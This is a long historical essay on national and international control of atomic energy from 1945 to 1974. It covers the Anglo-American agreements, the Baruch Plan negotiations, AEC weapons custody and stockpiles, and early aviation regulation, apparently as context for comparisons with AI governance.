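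Parliament gave powers over atomic energy to the Minister of Supply, whose department already bought weapons for the armed forces. He could inspect plants, take over mineral rights and require licences for producing or using atomic energy. The secrecy clause covered information about atomic plants, a narrower category than the American "restricted data". Britain had no independent commission and no equivalent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

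On 8 January 1947, two months after Britain's Atomic Energy Act became law, Attlee and five other ministers met as a special committee and secretly decided to build an atomic bomb, without consulting the full Cabinet. The government told Parliament in May 1948, in a brief answer to a question. Parliament had given the minister power to develop atomic energy but had not voted on building a bomb.

### What the dates measure

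Governments that acted by decree moved faster than those that needed a statute, but the decrees and the American Act served different purposes. Stalin was turning a small wartime project into a large industry, and de Gaulle was starting an agency almost from nothing. The United States had taken the comparable step in 1942 with the Manhattan Project, and the Act of 1946 decided who would take over what the project had produced.

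Canada and Britain are fairer comparisons with the United States. All three countries had an elected legislature and an atomic programme inherited from the war, and they passed their laws within a hundred days of one another. Congress acted first, although it had the most property to assign and the only serious dispute over who should hold it. The similar timing suggests that the American speed was not unusual. However, the three cases are not fully independent, because the governments were partners and followed one another's plans.

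The order of the countries also depends on which date is treated as the finish. Canada's Act came into force on 12 October 1946, 432 days after Hiroshima, and Britain's took effect as soon as it received royal assent. The American commission did not take over the plants until 513 days after Hiroshima.

The two governments that acted fastest chose different kinds of control. The Soviet Union, which moved first, created a secret weapons programme under a police chief. France came next and created a civilian agency under a scientist who opposed the bomb, though officials at the agency later helped make a French bomb possible. Of the three slower countries, Canada kept to civilian work, while the United States and Britain made weapons under civilian authorities. Whether a country built bombs depended more on what its leaders wanted and what its allies would provide than on how quickly it founded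 an agency or whether military officers ran it.

### The promises made at Quebec and Hyde Park

Britain had expected substantial help from the United States. British scientists had helped persuade the American government that a bomb was feasible, and Britain had agreed not to duplicate the large American plants during the war. Roosevelt and Churchill approved the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. Under its terms, neither country would use the bomb against the other, use it against anyone else without the other's consent, or pass information to third parties unless both agreed.

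Under the agreement, the two countries would fully share research in fields where both were working, but would share information on large plants only through special arrangements designed to finish the wartime project quickly. Churchill also let the American President decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war. Britain therefore could not rely on the agreement for help with its own peacetime reactors.

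Britain had a better claim under the note that Roosevelt and Churchill signed at Hyde Park in September 1944. When Stimson asked for a copy in 1945, Churchill enclosed a photographic one in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The note promised "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, until both sides chose to end it. On 16 November 1945, Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a third paper stating their desire for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy.

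The British and Americans soon disagreed about what those words meant. Arneson, a State Department official, explains in the memorandum *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that Britain had announced plans for large reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help with them. Attlee thought the November 1945 agreement covered this. Truman replied that he had promised to share only basic scientific information, and that nobody had told him he was committing the United States to help build a reactor. Attlee asked King to support the British interpretation, but King declined, according to State Department papers (1946).

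In April 1946 the talks broke down in the Combined Policy Committee, a body of American, British and Canadian officials set up by the Quebec Agreement. The American members argued that the United Nations Charter would require them to register any new arrangement, and that publicity could harm the coming negotiations on international control. They also worried about putting plutonium plants in Britain, which an enemy could attack more easily than North America.

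More than three months before Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, his officials were already withholding the information Britain wanted. Until he signed it in August, he could have changed that policy himself. The Act banned sharing restricted data, so Congress would then have to amend the law before Britain could get the information.

### Why Congress did not know

Roosevelt had made both wartime promises himself, without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. During the war he could hardly have put them before Congress without revealing the bomb. After he died, the responsible officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park paper. In *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1990), Arneson said that a naval officer had seen the British code name "tube alloys", thought it might refer to torpedo tubes, and put the document in a Navy file. Arneson told this story about the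 Quebec Agreement, but it fits the missing Hyde Park paper much better.

Nobody told Congress about the Quebec Agreement, although some people in the government knew of it. The agreement named Bush and Conant as members of the Combined Policy Committee, and both later testified for the May–Johnson bill. Arneson recalled that the two men feared Roosevelt had exceeded his war powers, and that Bush did not want to help Britain's postwar atomic industry. In 1946 officials also had reason to stay silent because they wanted to avoid publicity before the United Nations talks. By then a British MP had already described parts of the agreement in the Commons, on 30 October 1945, and the same MP later reminded the House of this (Hansard, 1951).

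On 12 May 1947, Acheson finally told the Joint Committee that the United States had promised to ask another country's permission before using the bomb. According to Arneson, the members were furious, and several walked out.

McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen the agreement. He may have meant it, but the reaction in Congress suggests he was wrong. When members learned of the promises in 1947, they wanted to cancel the part that gave Britain a veto. Earlier disclosure might have won Britain an exception for reactor information, but it might equally have led the senators to reject the wartime agreements openly, especially after the spy arrests in Canada in February 1946.

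### How far the Act caused the British bomb

Britain had planned Harwell and its plutonium reactors before Truman signed the Act, and plutonium gave it the means to make weapons. British leaders also did not want to depend on another country for their defence, and they expected a great power to have the most important modern weapon. The ministers' decision to build a bomb in January 1947, five months after Truman signed the Act, was therefore not simply a result of it.

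France is a rough test of whether Britain would have built a bomb without the Act. No American President had promised France atomic cooperation, yet it built a bomb too. Vaïsse (1992), in *Le choix atomique de la France (1945-1958)*, concludes that France's choice owed more to competition among allies than to an enemy threat. If concern for status within an alliance could lead France to build a bomb, it could probably have led Britain to build one without the Act. The Act did make the British programme more separate and more expensive, because British engineers had to solve problems that Americans had already solved.

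A new arrangement in January 1948 gave Britain only limited relief. It was called a modus vivendi, an informal working arrangement, so that it would not need the Senate's approval. The Americans wanted to end the British veto, and they also wanted uranium, because the two countries had been dividing new ore equally and Britain had built up a stock of about 3,200 tons. Britain gave up the veto and most of its stock, and let the United States take all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years. In return, Britain could exchange information in nine agreed areas and no longer needed the President's approval for commercial uses. Under Secretary of State Lovett told the Joint Committee that, in exchanging information, "we stand to learn more than we give" (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948).

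Even this limited exchange alarmed Congress. According to Hewlett and Duncan, an AEC official authorised the metallurgist Cyril Smith to discuss the "basic metallurgy of plutonium" at Harwell. When Strauss and Hickenlooper found out on 12 August 1948, Hickenlooper went to the Pentagon to protest that the British were preparing to make bombs. Sumner Pike, the acting chairman, sent cables to stop Smith, who was touring Scotland and the Lake District with his family and had not yet gone to Harwell. Officials who checked the negotiating record found that the British had never hidden their intention to produce plutonium.

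Some Americans then considered a real partnership. In January 1949 Oppenheimer, Conant and a group of officials met at Princeton. Nobody there favoured trying to block the British, and the group concluded that the United States, Britain and Canada should coordinate their programmes and share everything, including weapons information. In return, all three would place their plants where strategy required, which might have meant fewer in Britain. Arneson recalled that the governments were close to a new agreement when the arrest of Klaus Fuchs in early 1950 ended the talks. Fuchs, a senior physicist at Harwell, had spied for the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, and senators who had opposed sharing secrets with Britain could now cite his case.

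### The repair of 1958

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 without the full American help it had wanted. Churchill's government published the Quebec Agreement in 1954 (UK Parliament, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States*, 1943). The modus vivendi that replaced it was still unpublished that April, according to Hansard (1954).

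Congress relaxed the ban in stages. According to Arneson, its 1951 amendment mainly helped cooperation with Canada. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed officials to tell NATO allies about the general characteristics of weapons and how they fitted into war plans. Neither change restored the wartime partnership in designing bombs.

Two events made a larger change easier to defend. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, which showed that it was catching up in military technology, and Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November. In January 1958 Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, proposed letting the President share atomic information with allies that contributed substantially to American defence. Ten years earlier, he had been the commissioner most opposed to sharing with Britain.

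Congress amended the law that summer but reserved the most sensitive weapons information for allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. In practice this meant Britain, which had already built its own bomb. In July 1958 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allowed them to exchange information on weapon design and let Britain buy an American reactor for its first nuclear submarine.

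## Why international control took decades

Efforts to control atomic energy internationally are as old as efforts to control it in the United States. In July 1944, the month of the first proposal for an American law, Niels Bohr wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt on international control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Bohr warned of an arms race and called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. He did not explain how anyone would inspect plants or dispose of weapons. In September, Bush and Conant told Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years, and suggested inspections by an international organisation.

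### From Washington to the United Nations

On 15 November 1945, Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly of them (Truman Library, 1945). They offered to exchange basic science with any nation that did the same, but held back industrial details until there were "effective enforceable safeguards", because much of the same knowledge would help a country build bombs. They also proposed a United Nations commission that would work in stages, with each stage building enough confidence to begin the next.

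Byrnes took the idea to Moscow in December. He omitted key passages about the stages from the American proposal, which upset Truman, and had to restore them. Stalin agreed to the commission, and the General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946, more than six months before Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) quotes the resolution, which gave the commission four tasks taken almost word for word from the November declaration: exchanging basic science, limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses, removing atomic weapons from national armaments, and protecting countries that kept the rules from those that broke them. The governments had agreed on what to do but not on whether disarmament or safeguards should come first.

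### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare the American position. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former War Department official. They gave most of the work to five consultants: Lilienthal, Oppenheimer, and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. The five worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks and finished on 16 March 1946.

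In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explained that they had first looked for a way to make inspection work, but unanimously gave up on it as the main safeguard. Plants for power and plants for bombs were much the same, so inspectors would have to work out what the owner intended. A single gaseous-diffusion plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also need to keep track of where scientists worked, and probably students too. The group doubted that able people would take such dreary jobs. They also thought inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind and would not know how to look for a plant that used a principle they had never heard of.

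The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and that only the Authority do research on atomic explosives. A government that opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever its purpose, so other countries would not have to prove that it wanted a bomb. This could work because every known route to a bomb needed uranium. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors, and power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel from the Authority. The consultants expected the Authority's plants to produce about half of all atomic power.

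Congress was applying much the same principle at home that spring, but the international plan was stricter about mining, since the American Act let private companies own uranium ore.

A government might still seize the Authority's plants on its territory, and the consultants admitted that the Authority could give them only a token guard. For protection, they wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries. A seizure would then warn the other countries, which could use similar facilities on their own territory to start making bombs too.

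The plan was least attractive to the Soviet Union during the transition. The United States would share its knowledge and hand over its plants in stages, and the consultants left the date it would stop making bombs to later negotiation. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year effort by up to a year. In a published report that Soviet officials could also read, the consultants assured Americans that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still be in a "favorable position" with regard to atomic weapons.

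### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the new commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and presented his own version on 14 June 1946. It kept the Authority but left more room for private companies in mining and refining.

Baruch's most important additions concerned punishment. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could penalise a country only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all agreed, so any of the five could protect itself with a veto. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for breaking the atomic rules, with no veto. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for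 debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the whole control system was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a three-page draft treaty, catalogued as the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Governments would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any they had within three months. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. When Gromyko defended this in July as a matter of national sovereignty, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, listed earlier weapons bans that had failed, according to the newspaper report *Soviet's Proposal* (Papers Past). He said thirty countries had signed a 1925 agreement against using gas and bacteria in war, yet all the major powers had kept researching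 both.

Baruch and Gromyko spent much of the following months arguing about the veto, an issue several Americans thought unimportant. Henry Wallace pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act, even to go to war, whatever the Security Council's voting rules were. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar objections. But Baruch had told the American public that it was essential to stop countries from vetoing punishment for violations, so he found it hard to compromise.

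The Soviet side changed its position slightly. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the government appeared to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. By December Gromyko also accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote, but he still insisted on the veto over punishment.

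The UN commission voted on 30 December 1946. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that ten countries supported the American principles while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and called the result a triumph for the American plan. (OSTI's *International control* dates the vote to 31 December, the deadline for sending the report to the Security Council.) But the plan could not take effect without the Soviet Union, which had a veto in the Security Council. The AEC took over the American plants at midnight on 31 December.

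Token debate on the plan continued into 1948. Later agreements were much less ambitious than the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and none of them put the world's uranium mines or plutonium plants under international ownership.

| International step | Date | Time since Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Truman–Attlee–King declaration | 15 November 1945 | 101 days |
| UN resolution creating the commission | 24 January 1946 | 171 days |
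| Commission's vote on the American plan | 30 December 1946 | 511 days |
| International Atomic Energy Agency established | 29 July 1957 | Almost 12 years |
| Partial test ban signed | 5 August 1963 | 18 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | 5 March 1970 | 24 years 7 months |
| SALT I agreements signed | 26 May 1972 | 26 years 9 months |

Röhrlich, a historian of the atomic agency, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

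### Why states took longer than Congress

The atomic energy bill bound even the House members who voted against it, but no majority could bind the Soviet Union. Frederick Dunn, who directed an institute of international studies at Yale, described the problem in his introduction to *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), which was circulating in draft that February. Governments would have to accept atomic control voluntarily because there was "no supreme power to impose it from above". Yet each had reason to distrust the others' promises, since a country that secretly built bombs could dominate all those that had kept their word, and it would gain more as more countries obeyed the treaty.

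Enforcement was also harder between states than within one. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the government could prosecute an American who kept plutonium without permission, and doing so carried no risk of war. If the violator was a great power, Baruch's promise of swift punishment meant a threat of war. Abolishing the veto would not have made that threat less dangerous to carry out.

Congress also only had to assign plants the American government already owned, whereas the Atomic Development Authority would have had to take mines and factories from governments that were competing for uranium and wanted to keep what they had.

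Inspection threatened the Soviet Union in a way it did not threaten Du Pont or General Electric. Soviet officials feared that foreign inspectors would find their plants and mines, which an enemy could then bomb. They had some reason to worry, since several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. Stalin also wanted to keep foreigners out because openness could weaken his rule. But American officials knew very little about the Soviet programme, so they would not have trusted a treaty without extensive inspections. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have given Washington enough information without making Moscow fear for its survival.

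Inspection was the only familiar safeguard Dunn had found that looked promising, but its record was discouraging. Inspectors working under international narcotics agreements had exposed some violations but achieved almost nothing when a national government protected the offenders.

The two governments also disagreed about the order of steps. Baruch proposed surveying the world's uranium early and letting the United States keep its bombs until the end of the process. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, its uranium supplies and the state of its research, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Gromyko wanted the bombs banned first. He argued in the UN Security Council on 14 February 1947 that a full system of control would inevitably take time to work out and that a ban should not have to wait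 for it (official record, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947).

The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed an order of steps that protected itself. If the United States had destroyed its bombs within three months, it would have given up its advantage before learning whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Soviet Union would have given up secrets by opening its mines to inspectors first, while the Americans were still making weapons. Smaller stages could have reduced these risks, but one side would still have had to go first at each stage.

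### Whether a deal was possible

Some of the American mistakes were avoidable. Baruch knew little about atomic energy, appointed friends who knew little more, and spent months arguing over the veto, a dispute with little practical value. He could have offered to reveal American secrets or pause bomb production in return for the uranium survey. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of recent scholarship, reports the view that the Soviet Union rejected his plan because it seemed designed to cement the American advantage. If that view is right, a fairer offer might have had a better chance.

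Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure to agree on international control "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to cause it. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and expected to stay ahead for years. Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb was already ten months old when Baruch presented the American plan. Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran were destroying what trust remained. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as equal military strength, or Stalin's death in late 1945 and a more accommodating successor. They acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

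Gromyko supported the pessimistic reading forty years later, saying he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. But he added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", which makes his evidence less clear. If Stalin refused partly because he expected Truman to refuse, an American offer to disarm early might have mattered. However, no President could easily have made that offer, and Stalin could have accepted it while continuing his programme in secret. The cables that Holloway describes do not settle the question either. Stalin and Molotov used them to improve the Soviet proposals, but Holloway thinks this made sense even if neither man wanted an agreement, because a reasonable-sounding alternative would help deny Washington any political benefit from its monopoly.

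Better American diplomacy might have kept the talks going longer or won a modest agreement on exchanging scientists. It would have been much less likely to persuade both governments to give up atomic weapons in 1946.

### Whether the Act hindered diplomacy

Congress had largely met the State Department's objection to a domestic law by letting later treaties override the Act. The ban on exchanging industrial information continued existing policy, and Congress stated the condition for sharing it in almost the same words that Truman, Attlee and King had used in November 1945. But the Act let Congress decide when the condition had been met.

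In the declaration, the three leaders had also promised to publish further discoveries in basic science, but under the Act many of these would be restricted data until the AEC released them. This could have slowed the UN talks, because Barnard and colleagues had warned that other delegations could not judge the American plan without some facts that were still secret. Most of these facts were theoretical, and a committee of project scientists had already recommended releasing them sooner or later for America's own benefit. The AEC had the power to release them, so the Act added a step but did not prevent their release.

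The timing also makes it harder to blame the Act for the delay. Baruch and Gromyko had both presented their plans by 19 June, six weeks before Truman signed the Act, and they already disagreed over the veto and the order of disarmament. Baruch had also told the commission that national atomic agencies should be subordinate to the international one wherever necessary, and had offered the delegates a booklet prepared for McMahon's committee.

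The political fight over the bill probably did more harm to international control than the bill's text did. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the fight made international control a more partisan issue and took up the time of scientists who might otherwise have campaigned for it. They quote the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that in 1946 American scientists gave "far more energy and thought" to civilian control than to their government's international plans. The partisan effect is less certain than the distraction, since the Republicans Vandenberg and Millikin helped to save McMahon's bill. But more criticism from the scientists would have reached Truman and Baruch, not Stalin, whose agreement was also needed.

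Delaying the Act would also have had drawbacks. If Congress had waited for the UN commission's first report, Groves would still have been running the plants in 1947, and Congress would still have had no agreement to write into law.

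## What civilian control achieved and failed to achieve, 1947 to 1974

Congress founded the AEC quickly, but civilian control did not keep atomic weapons scarce. The AEC built nearly all of the 31,255 weapons the United States had in 1967, up from 13 in 1947, the agency's first year.

The government kept most of these totals secret for decades. The U.S. Department of Energy published the figures for 1949 to 1961 in *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The later figures below come from its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

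| Year | Warheads | What the armed services held |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | None |
| 1950 | 299 | Some bombs without their nuclear cores |
| 1953 | 1,169 | A few dozen complete weapons early in the year, more from June |
| 1956 | 3,692 | Weapons of up to 600 kilotons at military bases and on ships |
| 1959 | 12,298 | About four-fifths of the stockpile |
| 1961 | 22,229 | More than 90 per cent |
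| 1966 | 31,175 | About 94 per cent |
| 1967 | 31,255 | All finished weapons |
| 1974 | 28,537 | All finished weapons |

*The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein 2012) explains that the AEC had nuclear material for 13 bombs in 1947, which may be why the official figure is higher than Rosenberg's estimate of seven. In 1960 the AEC built 7,178 warheads, almost 20 a day. The stockpile's total explosive power peaked that year at about 20,500 megatons, roughly a million times that of the Nagasaki bomb.

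The commissioners shared the choice of these numbers with the Defense Department and the President. Under a procedure that Truman approved in September 1952, the Defense Department stated how many weapons it wanted, the AEC proposed how fast to make them, and the President decided. Lilienthal had complained in 1949 that the military's requirements were arbitrary. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, agrees and attributes the growth to rivalry between the services, a belief that better weapons would bring security, and an idea of deterrence flexible enough to justify almost any request.

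In 1956 and 1957 General James Gavin told the Joint Committee that the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, almost five times the largest stockpile the country ever had. Civilian commissioners deserve little of the credit for keeping the stockpile far smaller, since Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the same committee that he saw no need for a major expansion of the AEC's plants.

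### A producer of weapons, not an arms-control body

The AEC took over the plants 513 days after Hiroshima, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force more than 24 years after the bombing. National and international control had different tasks, so these dates don't show that national control works faster. Diplomats were trying to limit what several governments could build. Mazuzan and Walker (1984) explain in *Controlling the Atom* that Congress made the production of weapons and their materials the AEC's main job and put peaceful uses second. The agency could do that job perfectly and still leave the world more dangerous. Because the 1946 Act was not meant to limit weapons, it was not a fair test of national arms control.

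By September 2023 the stockpile had fallen to 3,748 warheads, 88 per cent below its peak. In 1993 the U.S. Department of Energy attributed recent retirements to treaty obligations and to commitments the United States had made on its own. The stockpile had already dropped to 25,830 in 1971, the year before the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their missiles, so such a treaty did not cause the first decline.

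### How the military got the bombs

Truman's decision of July 1948 to keep the bombs in civilian custody lasted intact for less than two years. Even during that time, the AEC relied on soldiers to look after them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes one storage site with eleven AEC employees and about 500 military personnel. The soldiers inspected and maintained the weapons under AEC supervision, which weakened the argument that only civilian scientists could do this work.

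In June 1950 Truman gave the services 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear cores for training. After the Korean War began, he let them store more in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, so that aircraft would only have to bring the cores from the United States. On 6 April 1951 he approved the transfer of a small number of cores as well. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, telephoned the White House when he heard of the request, but Truman had already decided. Dean called the transfer the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" for part of the war reserve, according to a paper that Belk sent to President Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961 (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*).

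In June 1953 President Eisenhower allowed the services to have a core for every assembly deployed at sea or on territory under American control. Two years later he authorised them to hold hydrogen bombs too, but kept any weapon above 600 kilotons, about thirty times the Nagasaki bomb, in AEC custody. The AEC therefore had to post civilian custodians at bomber bases and on ships. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson objected that a civilian's presence aboard a warship could reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying, however good his cover story.

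The AEC and the Defense Department solved this in 1956 by making military officers the AEC's custodians. A ship's captain could then hold a hydrogen bomb on behalf of the AEC, even though the agency was supposed to keep such weapons out of military hands. According to Belk, the commissioners made no concerted effort to invoke civilian control after the spring of 1956. In February 1959, Eisenhower transferred the remaining weapons at military bases and on ships to the Defense Department.

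By 1966 the AEC held about 1,800 weapons at eight sites that the Defense Department ran. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, pointed out that handing them over to the department would save 36 jobs and $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer on 10 February 1967, ending a dispute that had nearly wrecked the McMahon bill.

Wellerstein attributes the end of civilian custody to several developments rather than a single decision. The Soviet bomb made speed seem more important, later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal to keep custody, and new designs made it impractical to store the core separately. He adds that designers could have kept cores separable if civilian custody had been the government's main concern. Missiles made civilian custody harder still, because a crew with minutes to launch could not wait for a civilian to hand over the warhead.

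### What lasted

The rule that weapons moved only on the President's order remained in force after civilian custody ended. Eisenhower personally reviewed and signed each authorisation to deploy them. For secrecy, the letters he signed left out the numbers, which an aide kept on a separate paper.

Eisenhower also loosened the rule. In April 1956 he approved the automatic transfer of every finished weapon in AEC custody if certain military commanders declared a defence emergency, and gave advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. The services still acted on the President's authority, but he could now give it months or years in advance. In 1960 he replaced the automatic transfer with one that the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority had to order.

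The AEC's support for research was a clearer achievement. It paid for university physics and for national laboratories such as Argonne and Brookhaven, and it supplied radioactive isotopes to hospitals, factories and laboratories. The Army had begun the laboratories and the isotope shipments in 1946, so the AEC was expanding work it had inherited. The AEC also published regular reports, and the Joint Committee held hearings that left a public record of the kinds of disputes the Army had settled in private during the war.

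That record had large gaps. On 2 February 1960 the Joint Committee met in secret to discuss custody of American weapons intended for NATO allies. The public learned about the issue from a leak. Ramey recalls in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that a well-informed story appeared in a New York newspaper the next morning. Eisenhower then discussed the subject publicly, and the committee's chairman issued a restrained statement.

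### Whether the AEC helped later restraint

Defenders of the early institutions can cite how later presidents used them. In June 1965 Johnson set the first fixed ceiling on American nuclear weapons in Europe and ordered the services to fit the weapons there with locks as soon as practicable. He could do so partly because officials already had to bring him a plan for every deployment, after the State Department and the AEC had reviewed it. The ceiling stopped the growth in the number of weapons, but it was high. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the number in Europe at nearly 7,000 the following year. Wellerstein thinks Truman and Lilienthal were right to treat the bomb as special in the early years, and suspects that a more casual attitude could have been disastrous.

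Critics reply that the same institutions made secrecy and mass production routine. The government would not release the number of warheads, so citizens could not judge whether 10,000 or 30,000 were too many. The need for uranium also affected how officials treated miners. The AEC was the only legal buyer of American uranium until 1966, yet it denied that it had any duty to regulate safety in the mines. A federal committee concluded in 1995 that the government had failed to require ventilation or warn miners adequately about the radiation.

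The defenders' argument is strongest on presidential authority, which the May–Johnson bill would have weakened, and weaker on civilian ownership of the plants, which did little to limit their output. The critics are right about secrecy, because Congress wrote it into the Act and it survived the AEC. Their claim that the AEC caused the arms race is weaker, because the Soviet Union had no civilian commission and eventually built a larger stockpile than the United States.

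### Promoter and regulator: the Act of 1954

By the early 1950s critics complained that the 1946 Act left too little room for private companies, concentrated too much on weapons and kept too much secret, according to the reference article *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. Congress replaced it with *Public Law 703* (1954), which Eisenhower signed on 30 August. Companies could now own reactors under licence and see much more of the technical data they needed, but the government still owned the fuel until 1964. Congress left the section on military custody almost unchanged, according to *The President and the Bomb*.

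The new law kept the AEC making weapons but also required it to promote a private nuclear industry and protect the public from that industry's radiation. The relevant clause in the U.S. Code (2023) still calls for "widespread participation" in peaceful uses, as far as public health and safety allow. A practical reason to combine these jobs was that most people who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors. But an official who refused a licence on safety grounds would also be holding back a programme the agency was supposed to advance.

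A reactor near Detroit soon exposed the problem. In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more plutonium than it used, about 30 miles from the city. The AEC had invited companies to propose such projects and wanted this one to succeed. But in June its own expert safety committee reported that it lacked enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The core of a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted seven months earlier.

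The AEC did not publish the committee's report. Commissioner Thomas Murray disclosed the committee's doubts to Congress, and members of the Joint Committee protested, but on 4 August the AEC issued a construction permit. It argued that the companies would have to resolve the safety questions before they could get a licence to operate. Trade unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the AEC by seven votes to two. The dissenting judges thought that once the companies had spent millions on a reactor, the pressure to let it run would be hard to resist.

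In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked coolant in the finished reactor, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the AEC could say that its safeguards had worked. But the committee's doubts in 1956 had been reasonable, and the AEC had kept those doubts from the people who lived nearby.

In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven estimated for the AEC that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage, though they thought this very unlikely. Companies would not build reactors if they might have to pay that much. Congress therefore limited total compensation for one accident to $560 million, about 8 per cent of the estimated property damage, with the government covering most of it. This helped the industry grow but left the public with much of the risk.

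### The end of the AEC

During the 1960s more critics accused the AEC of being too lenient about radiation limits, reactor safety and where companies could build plants. The agency remained optimistic about the industry and predicted in 1973 that the country would need a thousand reactors by the end of the century. By 1974 both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted a separate regulator.

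President Ford signed the law abolishing the AEC on 11 October 1974. A new body, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, became responsible for licensing and safety and opened in January 1975. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories, reactor research and weapons plants, and Congress merged it into the new Department of Energy in 1977. Congress had separated the regulation of atomic energy from its promotion, but it left warhead production under civilian control and the warheads themselves in military custody.

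## Whether national rules came first in aviation, biotechnology and the internet

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act more than 23 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. Other technologies have not always followed that order. Governments signed a treaty on civil flying before the United States had a federal law on it, and they agreed to give up biological weapons 18 years before Congress made possessing one a crime.

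### Aviation

The earliest rules for flight were local. The Paris police restricted balloon flights in 1784, months after the first manned flight over the city. In 1819, according to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, the prefect of the surrounding department ordered balloonists to carry parachutes and banned experiments during the harvest.

Governments agreed on a treaty about air weapons in July 1899, more than four years before the Wright brothers' first flight. At The Hague, they promised not to drop explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature". The promise was limited. According to the ICRC's text of *Declaration (IV,1)* (1899), it lasted five years and applied only in wars among the signatories. It expired in September 1905. ICAO's historians write that a second conference did not renew it, but the U.S. State Department's *A Declaration Signed by the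 Delegates of the United States* (1907) shows that American delegates signed a new version in October 1907. Armies still bombed cities from the air in the First World War.

European governments first tried to agree on rules for ordinary flying in 1910. In 1908, at least ten German balloons had reportedly landed in France, carrying more than 26 people, most of them German officers. France invited other European governments to Paris, where delegates from 19 countries drafted a convention of 55 articles but did not reach an agreement. ICAO's *The Paris Convention of 1910* attributes the failure to politics and a dispute over whether countries had to treat foreign aircraft like their own. In a secret report a few years later, Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence instead explained that Britain believed a country had sovereignty over the air above its land, while Germany and some others thought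 the air was free to all.

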